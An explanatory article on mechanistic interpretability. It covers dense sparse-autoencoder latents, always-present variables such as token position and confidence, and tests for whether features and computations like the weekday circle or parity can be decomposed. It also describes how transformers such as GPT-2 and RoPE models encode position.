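# Always-present variables and non-decomposable computation in neural networks

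## What density means in a neural network

A neural network computes by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The networks discussed here are mostly language models, which read a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For each token, each layer holds a list called the *activation vector*, and these vectors must contain any information the network has extracted from the text so far.

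Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network computes by breaking it into parts that people can understand one at a time. Most of its recent methods assume that computation is sparse, meaning that a network may have an enormous number of parts but only a few matter on any given token, so a good explanation of that token can be short. The density of a part is the share of tokens on which it is active, and high density is a problem for this assumption. It has at least two possible causes. Some quantities, such as the current token's position in the text or the model's confidence in its next prediction, have a value on every input, so the parts that carry them are always active. Some computations might also be impossible to break into simpler parts. Explanations can mostly handle the always-present quantities by keeping track of them, but computations that can't be broken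 down, if they are common, would limit what sparse explanations can cover.

### Vectors, directions and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through the *residual stream*, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The standard account is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a set of reader's notes on that paper, describes the stream as just the sum of the layers' contributions, with nothing in the architecture processing the total.

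Writing a vector as numbers requires a *basis*, a set of directions along which to measure it. The choice of basis can greatly change how dense the vector is. An arrow of length 1 along the first of two axes has coordinates (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the arrow unchanged but makes its coordinates about (0.71, −0.71), so two are nonzero instead of one.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its directions special, such as an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. In theory the residual stream has no privileged basis, since one could rotate it, adjust the weights to compensate, and get a model that behaves identically. However, the Anthropic report *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirms that trained transformers do favour individual coordinates.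 It provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. Still, few researchers expect the raw coordinates to be the meaningful parts, so they look for meaningful directions, which can point anywhere.

A $d$-dimensional space can contain at most $d$ directions that are all at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly so. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use this to represent more features (roughly, properties of the input) than they have dimensions. This causes interference, in which one active feature makes others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. If features are rare, they are seldom active together, so there is little interference.

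Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks. They generated artificial features, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1, compressed them with a matrix $W$, and trained the network to recover them as

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, and every feature present on every example, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features became sparse, it packed in extra ones.

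A feature that is always on is a poor candidate for sharing dimensions with other features, because it would interfere with them on every token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, likewise says that dense features and important features tend to receive cleaner directions. This is tentative, since Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks.

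### The sparse autoencoder

If a network does pack features this way, one can try to unpack them. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry is a *latent*, with a direction it reads and a direction it writes. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Their encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of latent values $f$:

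$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

The decoder turns the latent values back into an approximation of the vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the directions the latents write, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are fixed offsets, or biases. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty, averaged over many tokens:

$$L_{\text{reconstruct}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

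$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \|f\|_1 = \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Bricken and colleagues also fix each column of $W_d$ at length 1. Without that constraint, training could shrink every $f_i$ and enlarge the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without turning off any latents.

Ideally, the penalty would be a count of active latents. But the count doesn't respond to small changes in the weights, so it gives ordinary training no useful gradient, and the sum of the $f_i$ is used instead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object that penalising the sum biases all active latents toward zero. Their TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*,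 give each latent a threshold and penalise the count itself, using an approximate gradient to train the thresholds.

A penalty on the number of active latents adds $\lambda p$ to the average loss for a latent active on a share $p$ of tokens. The latent therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the average squared error by more than $\lambda p$, which is an average of more than $\lambda$ per activation. This threshold is the same for a latent that is always active and one that is active once in a million tokens. The penalty depends only on the total number of activations, not on whether they come from a few constantly active latents or many rarely active ones.

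It is also unclear what an SAE finds when it works. Bricken and colleagues do not take a position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. However, they found similar features in two separately trained models and take this as a sign that the features have some existence beyond a single model.

### L0, density and the 10% line

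Two numbers summarise how sparse an SAE is. The density $p_i$ of latent $i$ is the fraction of tokens on which its value is nonzero. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. They are connected, because adding up all the densities gives L0:

$$L_0 = \sum_i p_i$$

In an SAE with $m$ latents, the average density is therefore $L_0/m$. For example, the TopK SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) has 32 active latents out of 4,096, so its average density is about 0.0078. Very different distributions of density across latents can have the same average. Ten latents could be active on every token, while the other 22 active latents vary from token to token among the remaining 4,086.

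Some SAEs keep such a large share of their latents on each token that the average latent must be dense. Gao and colleagues trained one with 2,048 latents that keeps 512 of them on each token, so the average latent is active on a quarter of all tokens, regardless of what the network is computing.

Researchers usually call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses this threshold, as do Rajamanoharan and colleagues for what they call very high frequency features. They found that in SAEs with about 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06% of latents, or fewer than 80, exceeded the threshold. That threshold is more than a hundred times the average density in such an SAE, which is below 0.08% when L0 is 100.

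The 10% threshold is arbitrary, and choosing a different one can change a result. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared their design with Gated SAEs, an earlier type that also determines separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. At the 10% threshold, the Gated SAEs had fewer high-frequency latents. At a 1% threshold, the two had comparable numbers, except that the Gated SAEs had considerably more where reconstruction was most accurate. Bricken and colleagues describe a "high density cluster" of latents centred on a density of around one in 100,000, which is high only compared with a group of mostly uninterpretable latents near one in ten million.

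### Why a constant can go into the bias

A quantity can be present on every token and still need no latents, provided it never changes. Suppose a variable has the value $q(t)$ on token $t$, has the average value $\mu$, and lies along the direction $v$. Its contribution to the activation vector is

$$q(t)\,v = \mu v + (q(t) - \mu)\,v.$$

The term $\mu v$ is the same on every token, and so is the decoder bias $b_d$, so the bias can absorb the term and the latents only have to represent the variation around the average. Bricken and colleagues build this into their SAE, which subtracts $b_d$ from the input and adds it back at the output. They initialize $b_d$ to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors.

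In the toy models, a feature that is always present is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A network that always outputs 0 for this feature has a mean squared error of 1/3. If the network instead uses a bias to always output 1/2, the error falls to 1/12, which is the feature's variance, even though the network still doesn't represent the feature at all.

A dimension whose value is always 1 can serve as a bias, according to the reader's notes on transformer circuits. Such a dimension would have a density of 100% and carry no information about the text.

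Subtracting a variable's average leaves both positive and negative values, but a latent's value can't be negative. An SAE can represent the variable with two latents that write in opposite directions, each active on perhaps half the tokens. Sun and colleagues find that dense latents tend to come in such pairs. The SAE could also shift the zero point so that every value is positive, and use one latent that is always active. The first option gives two latents with a density of about 50% each and the second gives one with a density of 100%, but both represent the same variable and add one to L0.

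### Three uses of one word

Researchers use "dense" for at least three things that matter here. (There is a further, harmless use. *Latent Terms* (2026), for instance, calls the raw activation vector dense, in contrast to the sparse code that an SAE makes from it.)

An *always-present variable* has a relevant value on every input. Whether a variable is always present depends on the network and its text, not on any SAE. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function on some subset of the inputs and calls the feature active on that subset. Under this definition, an always-present variable is a feature that is active on every input.

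A *dense latent* is an entry in one particular dictionary that fires on many tokens. It need not correspond to an always-present variable. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy aggregates of several sparse features. An always-present variable can also be represented without any dense latents. If a network represents such a variable along a curve, a large enough dictionary could cover the curve with a hundred latents, one for each stretch. Each latent would have a density of about 1% and count as sparse, although about one of them would be active on every token.

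A *non-decomposable computation* is one that cannot be faithfully described as simpler parts that people can study separately. Whether a computation qualifies depends on which parts are allowed. For example, a function that reports whether an odd number of its ten yes-or-no inputs are yes cannot be written as a sum of separate contributions from each input, because the effect of flipping any one input depends on the other nine. If intermediate steps are allowed, the same function is a chain of nine easy two-input comparisons. A computation can also need all its parts at once but run very rarely, so counting the tokens on which it is active would make it look sparse.

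Low density also doesn't prove that anything has been decomposed. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly, in effect by having a separate entry for each possible vector. That SAE would be as sparse as possible but wouldn't explain anything.

### Presence and splitting

How often something is present and whether it splits are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

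| | Can be split | Cannot be split |
|---|---|---|
| **Present on every input** | Position and confidence, as two separate variables | Disputed |
| **Present on some inputs** | Latitude and longitude of place names | The circle of weekdays |

Latitude and longitude only apply when the text names a place, and one can study either while ignoring the other. Engels and colleagues use them as a natural-language example of a separable feature. Days of the week are also an occasional topic, but in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found the seven days arranged in order around a circle. Locating a day on the circle takes two numbers that constrain each other. The researchers class the circle as irreducible, meaning it is neither a combination of independent parts nor a mixture of parts that never occur together.

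Position matters on every token. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop. Confidence is also present on every token, because the model always makes a prediction. The claim in the table is only that position and confidence can be separated from each other. The separation need not be perfect (a model may well be more confident late in a long text), and Engels and colleagues allow for degrees of reducibility because real data may not meet a strict definition.

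An always-present variable with no simpler parts is easy to imagine, but it is disputed whether trained networks contain any. One candidate is a token's position. Engels and colleagues cite Yedidia's earlier finding that GPT-2's learned position vectors form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. They distinguish this from their weekday example because the position vectors don't represent a concept drawn from the text and are separate from the rest of the model's parameters. Both the original superposition hypothesis and the multi-dimensional version that Engels and colleagues propose describe an activation vector as a sum of many *sparse* features. The standard theory therefore has no obvious place for the top row of the table and doesn't settle the dispute.

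Suppose a study reports a latent that is active on 40% of tokens. That figure alone isn't enough to place the latent in the table. It could reflect an always-present variable, a property of one particular dictionary, or a computation that needs all its parts at once. We also need to know whether another decomposition of the same network would give a lower density.

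## How to test whether something can be split

We can test whether a representation can be split into simpler parts by looking at how a feature's values are arranged in space. For a computation, we have to look at what the network does with those values.

### Separable features and mixtures

The test for representations comes from Engels and colleagues, who used it to classify the weekday circle. They take a feature $\mathbf{f}$ that gives a point in $d$-dimensional space for every input on which it is active. They call it reducible if some rotation $\mathbf{R}$ and shift $\mathbf{c}$ divide its coordinates into two groups,

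$$\mathbf{R}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c} = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{a} \\ \mathbf{b} \end{pmatrix},$$

such that the feature is either separable or a mixture. It is *separable* if $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are statistically independent, meaning that $p(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$. It is a *mixture* if the points fall into two sets that never overlap and $\mathbf{b}$ is always zero in one of them, so that this set needs fewer dimensions. One example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, if the network gives each breed its own direction, because a dog is only ever one breed.

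Real data rarely fit either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min_{\mathbf{R}} I(\mathbf{a}; \mathbf{b}),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing $\mathbf{a}$ reveals about $\mathbf{b}$. It is zero when they are independent, so a low index means that the feature is nearly separable. The mixture index is

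$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c} P\left(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c)^2]}\right).$$

In two dimensions, the mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band around a straight line. The band extends on each side by $\epsilon$ times the points' typical (root-mean-square) distance from the line. A high index means the feature is close to a mixture.

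Engels and colleagues estimate both indices only in two dimensions. For the separability index, they rescale the points to a standard size and try 1,000 rotation angles. At each angle, they sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid and compute the mutual information from the counts. For the mixture index, they set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and search for the best line by gradient descent, using a band whose soft edges sharpen during the search.

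### Seven days on a heptagon

Suppose the seven days of the week are equally likely and sit at the corners of a regular heptagon. Identifying the day takes $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits. For most rotations, no two points share a horizontal or vertical coordinate. Either coordinate then identifies the day, so the mutual information between the two coordinates is the full 2.81 bits.

The mutual information can only fall if some points share a coordinate. This happens when one corner lies on the horizontal axis, because the other six then form three pairs, with one point directly above the other in each pair. The horizontal coordinate has one value with probability 1/7 and three values with probability 2/7 each. The vertical coordinates are all still different, since no two lines joining corners of a regular heptagon are at right angles. The vertical coordinate therefore determines the horizontal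 one, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the horizontal coordinate:

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\log_2 7 + 3\cdot\tfrac{2}{7}\log_2\tfrac{7}{2} = \log_2 7 - \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 1.95 \text{ bits}.$$

A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so it can cover at most two of the seven points, or 29%. The same calculations for other regular polygons give quite different results.

| Equally likely categories | Minimum mutual information | Largest share on one line |
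|---|---|---|
| 3, on a triangle | 0.92 bits | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 4, on a square | 0 bits | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 7, on a heptagon | 1.95 bits | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| 12, on a dodecagon | 1.58 bits | 2 of 12 (17%) |

The triangle is close to a mixture, as expected for three mutually exclusive categories. The square is perfectly separable because its corners are the four combinations of two independent yes-or-no values. If a network placed the four seasons on a square, the test would class them as reducible, even though they form a cycle like the weekdays.

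Taken literally, the definition makes the heptagon a mixture too. A line through Monday and Tuesday contains two of the points and misses the other five, which is all the definition requires. The same is true of any finite set of separate points. Only the mixture index, which measures the share of points the line covers, distinguishes the heptagon from the triangle. It distinguishes the heptagon much less clearly from a smooth ring, whose index is about 22% at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

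### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues argue that SAEs can help to find circles, even though each latent writes a single direction. Two latents could span a circle's plane, but the SAE would need both of them to rebuild most points, and the sparsity penalty discourages this. A large dictionary is more likely to learn many latents spread around the circle. Neighbouring latents write similar directions, so clustering the latents by direction should group the circle's latents together.

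In GPT-2, the researchers grouped about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. They then rebuilt the activation vectors from one cluster at a time and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. They looked through about 500 clusters by hand and found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. The indices agreed fairly well with this inspection. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by the product of $S$ and $1 - M_\epsilon$, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th.

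In Mistral 7B, they inspected roughly 2,000 of about 2,700 clusters and found days and months again, but no other feature that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. They do not know whether such features are rare or whether the search missed them, for example because most have more than two dimensions.

### Whether the models use them

A circle in a plot might play no part in the model's computation. Engels and colleagues tested this with 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. GPT-2 has a circle for weekdays and another for months, but it answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get. Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday and 125 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

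In the two larger models, the researchers took the activation vector at the day or month token and changed its position on the circle to that of another day or month. They set the rest of the vector to its average so that the model could not recover the original day or month from it. They then compared the model's scores for the original answer and the answer that would be correct for the new day or month. In early layers, changing the position on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector.

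The size of the effect depended on how the circle was located. In layer 8 of Mistral, a circle fitted to the weekday questions left the original answer an average of 2.58 points behind the new one. With a plane found by clustering SAE latents, the gap was 2.01. When both were applied to layer 6 without refitting, the fitted circle no longer had any real effect, but the SAE plane still produced a gap of 2.32. The SAE plane is unlikely to be an artefact of the question set, because it came from general text and also works in a nearby layer.

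These experiments support the claim that Mistral uses this plane to compute the answer, but they do not show that it uses the whole ring, including the stretches between days. Engels and colleagues give some evidence for those stretches. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" move Mistral's representation toward Tuesday, and the representation of "weekend" lies between those of Saturday and Sunday.

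Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, directly tested whether the days of the week lie on a continuous ring, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a ring through the seven days in an early layer and moved the activation around it in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Clock times such as "9 am" shifted the representation along the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation along the ring barely affected the hour the model predicted for an event, while an equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the weekday activations formed seven clusters separated by empty space.

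Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday representation is more like seven discrete states than a continuous ring. If so, the feature is a mixture under the strict definition, and a sparse dictionary could represent it with one latent per day. The circular order would still be real, and Mistral could still use it for arithmetic. But the weekday feature is the best-known example of an irreducible feature in a language model, and it would be a less convincing one.

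### What the indices leave out

Both indices describe the distribution of a representation, so they depend on the text that produced it. In a corpus that mentions only Saturday and Sunday, the weekday circle shrinks to two points, which a single number can tell apart. The test would then give a different result for the same model.

The separability test allows only rotations and shifts, so it can miss independent parts. Suppose a network adds two independent variables, each spread evenly over a range, along directions 60 degrees apart. The points fill a slanted parallelogram, and no rotation makes its two coordinates independent, so the feature fails the test even though it is a sum of two independent parts. This could be common in networks that use superposition, since their directions need not be at right angles. Curved coordinates can also reveal parts that rotations miss. The GPT-2 circles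 are more like cones, because a feature's intensity appears as its distance from the centre. If intensity and day were independent, angle and distance would separate them, but the test doesn't allow that change of coordinates.

Finally, neither index depends on how often the feature is active, because Engels and colleagues define every probability over only the inputs on which it is active. Two features with the same shape therefore get the same scores, even if one is active on every token and the other on one token in a million.

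Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, and they also considered a computational one. Under it, a space is reducible if it can be divided into two pieces so that running the rest of the model on each piece separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running it on both together. They did not make this their main definition because it requires a specific set of prompts, which would rule out an automatic search.

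### Sums and interactions

The alternative definition asks whether a computation is a sum. If $F(x, y) = g(x) + h(y)$, then one person can study $g$ while another studies $h$, and neither needs to know what the other is doing. We can check for this by changing $x$ and seeing whether the effect depends on $y$. For a sum it never does, so for any pair of values of each input,

$$F(x, y) - F(x', y) - F(x, y') + F(x', y') = 0.$$

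The XOR function is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If both inputs start at 0 and change to 1, the left-hand side is $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$. No choice of $g$ and $h$ can produce XOR, because the effect of each input depends on the other, which is called an interaction.

Parity extends XOR to $k$ inputs, by reporting whether an odd number of them are 1. Replace each input by $s_i$, which is $+1$ if the input is 0 and $-1$ if it is 1. Parity is then a single product,

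$$s_1 s_2 \cdots s_k,$$

which is $-1$ when the number of ones is odd. Every function of $k$ bits has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of such products, with one possible term for each subset of the inputs. Parity consists entirely of the term that contains all $k$ of them, so it is a pure $k$-way interaction.

Smaller parts don't even give an approximate answer. Suppose the inputs are independent coin flips and a function $g$ ignores input $j$. Then

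$$E[g \cdot s_1 s_2 \cdots s_k] = E\Big[g \prod_{i \neq j} s_i\Big] \cdot E[s_j] = 0,$$

because $s_j$ averages to zero. With ten inputs, someone could add up any number of functions that each look at nine of them, and the total would still have no correlation with the parity of all ten.

However, a chain of $k - 1$ XORs computes parity exactly, as in the earlier ten-input example. A network can do each step with one ReLU, since for inputs of 0 and 1,

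$$x \text{ XOR } y = x + y - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1).$$

Another method is to count the ones and then check whether the count is odd, which takes a sum followed by a function of one number. The two methods have very different parts, but both give exact and understandable accounts of a function that cannot be written as a sum of smaller functions.

If we allow intermediate results, any function of a finite number of bits can be broken down into two-input logic gates, but some functions need many more gates than others. There are 16 kinds of two-input gate, and in a circuit with ten inputs and 60 gates, each gate input can come from at most 70 places. That allows fewer than $(16 \times 70^2)^{60}$, or about $2^{976}$, such circuits. There are $2^{1024}$ functions of ten bits, so almost all of them need more than 60 gates. Parity needs only nine, which makes it one of the simplest functions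 that use all ten inputs, even though it is as far from decomposable as a function can be when intermediate results aren't allowed.

To call a computation non-decomposable, we have to limit the size and number of the allowed parts as well as their kind. One way to limit size and number is to cap the parts' total description length. Without a limit on size, the whole computation can count as one part, and without a limit on number, every computation is decomposable.

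### Nearly decomposable systems

Few real systems divide cleanly, so a useful test must also allow some interaction between the parts. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the social scientist Herbert Simon, describes nearly decomposable systems, in which the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon and the economist Albert Ando had developed the idea in a 1961 article.

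Their example is a perfectly insulated building. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, after several hours each room is at nearly a single temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is almost uniform. If a table lists the rate of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, with each room's cubicles grouped together, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal. Every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number $\epsilon$.

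Simon concludes that in the short run, each subsystem of a system like this behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building as a whole.

The choice of $\epsilon$ determines what counts as a part. Setting it just below the strength of a covalent bond divides matter into molecules. Simon notes that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems but far from rare in nature. He reasons that complex systems evolve much faster from stable intermediate pieces. But he also allows that systems without such a structure may largely escape our observation and understanding. Similarly, the mechanisms that interpretability researchers have explained so far may be the ones that were easiest to split.

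Simon argues that an economy is nearly decomposable except for consumption, which is strongly linked to most other parts. An always-present variable, such as a network's estimate of its own confidence, could play a similar role if many otherwise separate mechanisms used it. The table of interactions would then have a full row and column for that variable, but the rest could still form blocks. Researchers would still be able to analyse each block separately for a given value of the variable.

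Simon's framework fits neural networks imperfectly. In the heat example, a fixed number describes how strongly one cubicle affects another, and the effects add up. Parity has no such fixed numbers, because flipping a bit can turn the output on or off depending on the other bits. A table of pairwise strengths can reveal blocks only if those strengths are reasonably stable across inputs.

### When any mapping will do

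Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a proposed set of parts matches the activations of a real network. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm with intermediate variables and chooses a map from activation vectors to those variables. They run the network on two inputs, copy one variable's value from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that come out as predicted is the interchange intervention accuracy.

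The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that there are at most countably many possible inputs, as is true of text, and that no two inputs produce the same activation vector in any layer. It also assumes that every output is reachable from every layer and that the network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Roughly, the theorem holds because each activation vector then identifies its input. An unrestricted map can do all of the algorithm's computation itself, by working out what the algorithm would do with that input and choosing an activation vector that makes the network produce the same output.

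Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using a task in which a language model has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. With flexible non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. Linear maps came close to 100% only when the model had finished training. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In a different task, one of the three algorithms they tested stayed at around 50% accuracy even with non-linear maps, which they attributed to the maps' limited capacity.

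If every map is allowed, we can match any computation to an algorithm with parts of our choosing, so finding a match is trivial and no computation is non-decomposable. Restricting the maps to rotations, as Engels and colleagues do for representations, gives the claim that a computation is non-decomposable some content again. Some evidence also supports restricting them to linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation of a causal variable, although small recurrent networks do have clearly non-linear ones. But a restriction that suits the known examples could still hide parts that no one has found.

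Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. In their thought experiment, a language model stores the gender of a sentence's subject along one direction, which no later step uses, and controls whether the verb is singular or plural along another. A map could combine the two into a single diagonal direction. Swapping "man" for "woman" along that diagonal would then change the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender. When they trained linear maps to make such swaps succeed in pretrained models, they found false matches of this kind on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful account but not sufficient. The weekday circle is less vulnerable to this problem than most such results, because Engels and colleagues never trained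 the plane to make the interventions work. They either fitted it to the names of the days or found it by clustering latents.

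## How networks carry position and confidence

By studying weights, individual neurons and attention patterns, researchers have traced how networks carry position and confidence. This evidence doesn't depend on a sparsity penalty or dictionary size, so it is a useful check on SAE results.

### Adding position to the input

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A head compares the current token with each earlier one and assigns each earlier token a weight. Each comparison is independent of the two tokens' positions unless the model supplies that information.

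GPT-2 does this by adding a learned vector for each of its 1,024 possible positions. For the prompt "Hello my name is Adam", *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* numbers "Hello" as 1 and "Adam" as 5, because a start marker takes position 0. In the notation of Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the residual stream for token $t_i$ at position $i$ starts as

$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i),$$

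and every later component adds its own contribution. At this point position is as easy to isolate as a variable can be. We can replace pos(5) with pos(50) and leave the token's part exactly as it was.

An attention head can use the helix to tell roughly where a token is in the text, but would find it hard to pick out a neighbouring token. Suppose two coordinates of the position vector trace a circle, $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$. Moving back by one token is then the same rotation everywhere in the text, so a head could look for the previous token with a single matrix. Its score for position $j$ would be $\cos(\omega(i - 1 - j))$, which is highest at $j = i - 1$. But if one turn takes 500 positions, the positions on either side of the right one score only 0.008% lower. To separate them, the head would need very large weights or some direction that varies faster with position.

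Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of the position vectors in three GPT-2 models vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. A transformer layer normalises the vector it reads by dividing it by a measure of its size. If position vectors grew longer through the text, the token's share of the normalised vector would shrink. Gibson suggests that stable lengths may help limit this effect.

Individual neurons also respond to position. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Across 100 million tokens, they found that only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. Some of these were position neurons, whose activation depends on a token's absolute position and not on the token itself or its context. The researchers identified them by the mutual information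 between activation and position. These neurons are mostly in layers 0 to 2, and their activation varies with position in a variety of patterns. The researchers note that the neurons are a little surprising, since the learned position vectors could have supplied the same outputs directly.

To find out which components could use position, we can compare the directions that the position vectors occupy with the directions that each head or neuron reads. Wang does this for every pair of components in a model with the coefficient

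$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $W$ is the matrix that writes, $R$ is the matrix that reads, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is zero if every direction read is at right angles to every direction written. A high value shows only that the weights permit communication. We still need an intervention to show that the reader depends on position.

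Deeper in the network, attention mixes position with content, so the original position vector is no longer available as a separate term. One remedy is to average. For text $c$ and position $i$, we can write the activation vector as

$$h_{c,i} = \mu + p_i + q_c + r_{c,i},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $p_i$ is the average deviation at position $i$ across texts, and $q_c$ is the average deviation of text $c$ across positions. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) divides activations along these lines. The leftover $r_{c,i}$ contains everything specific to that text at that position, including any interaction between the two. If it is large, position and context aren't simply adding up.

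### Position without a position vector

Most open language models now use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which adds nothing to the residual stream. For each token, a head computes a query $q$, which expresses what the token is looking for, and a key $k$, which other tokens' queries match against. RoPE divides both into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Undoing one rotation and applying another leaves only the difference between them, so the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

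$$\ell_{ij} = (R(i)q_i)\cdot(R(j)k_j) = q_i^{T} R(j-i)\, k_j.$$

The rotations therefore supply only the distance between two tokens, but attention in trained RoPE models also varies with absolute position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces this to two sources.

The first is the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The head converts its scores into weights that add up to one:

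$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{ij})}{\sum_{k=0}^{i}\exp(\ell_{ik})}.$$

The sum in the denominator has $i + 1$ terms, so it depends on the token's position. If all the scores were equal, the tenth token would give a tenth of its attention to the first token, and the hundredth token would give a hundredth. A head that copied a fixed vector from the first token would then write less of that vector at each later token, and later layers could use the amount as a measure of position.

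The second source is the position-dependent content already in the residual stream. Part of it comes from the first token, which can attend only to itself, so if every text opens with the same start marker, the vector at that position is the same across texts at each layer. Replacing the marker's embedding in Llama-3.2-3B removed 40% of this second component over the first five positions.

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of the variation in attention scores absolute position explains beyond what distance explains. Averaged over heads, this share was 1.4% in Llama-3.2-3B, 1.5% in Qwen-2.5-3B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. Nearly all of it came early in the text, with 25–31% for the first five positions and 0.3% past position 200. When the researchers removed the causal mask, the average fell to 35% of its original value in Llama, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral. When they switched off the rotations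 instead, it rose by a factor of two to three, which suggests that the rotations had partly obscured position information in the residual stream. These tests only approximately separate the effects of the mask and the rotations, because the models were trained with a mask and compute different activations without one.

They also tried to remove position from Llama-3.2-1B. Deleting the one direction that best predicts position reduced their measure by only 3%. Disabling the 52 heads that attend most to the first token reduced it by 8%, and disabling 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. Position in this model is therefore not a single number stored along one line, but the 3% figure doesn't rule out a small subspace of several directions. GPT-2's position code is a helix, which doesn't fit on a line, so deleting one direction would leave most of that code intact too.

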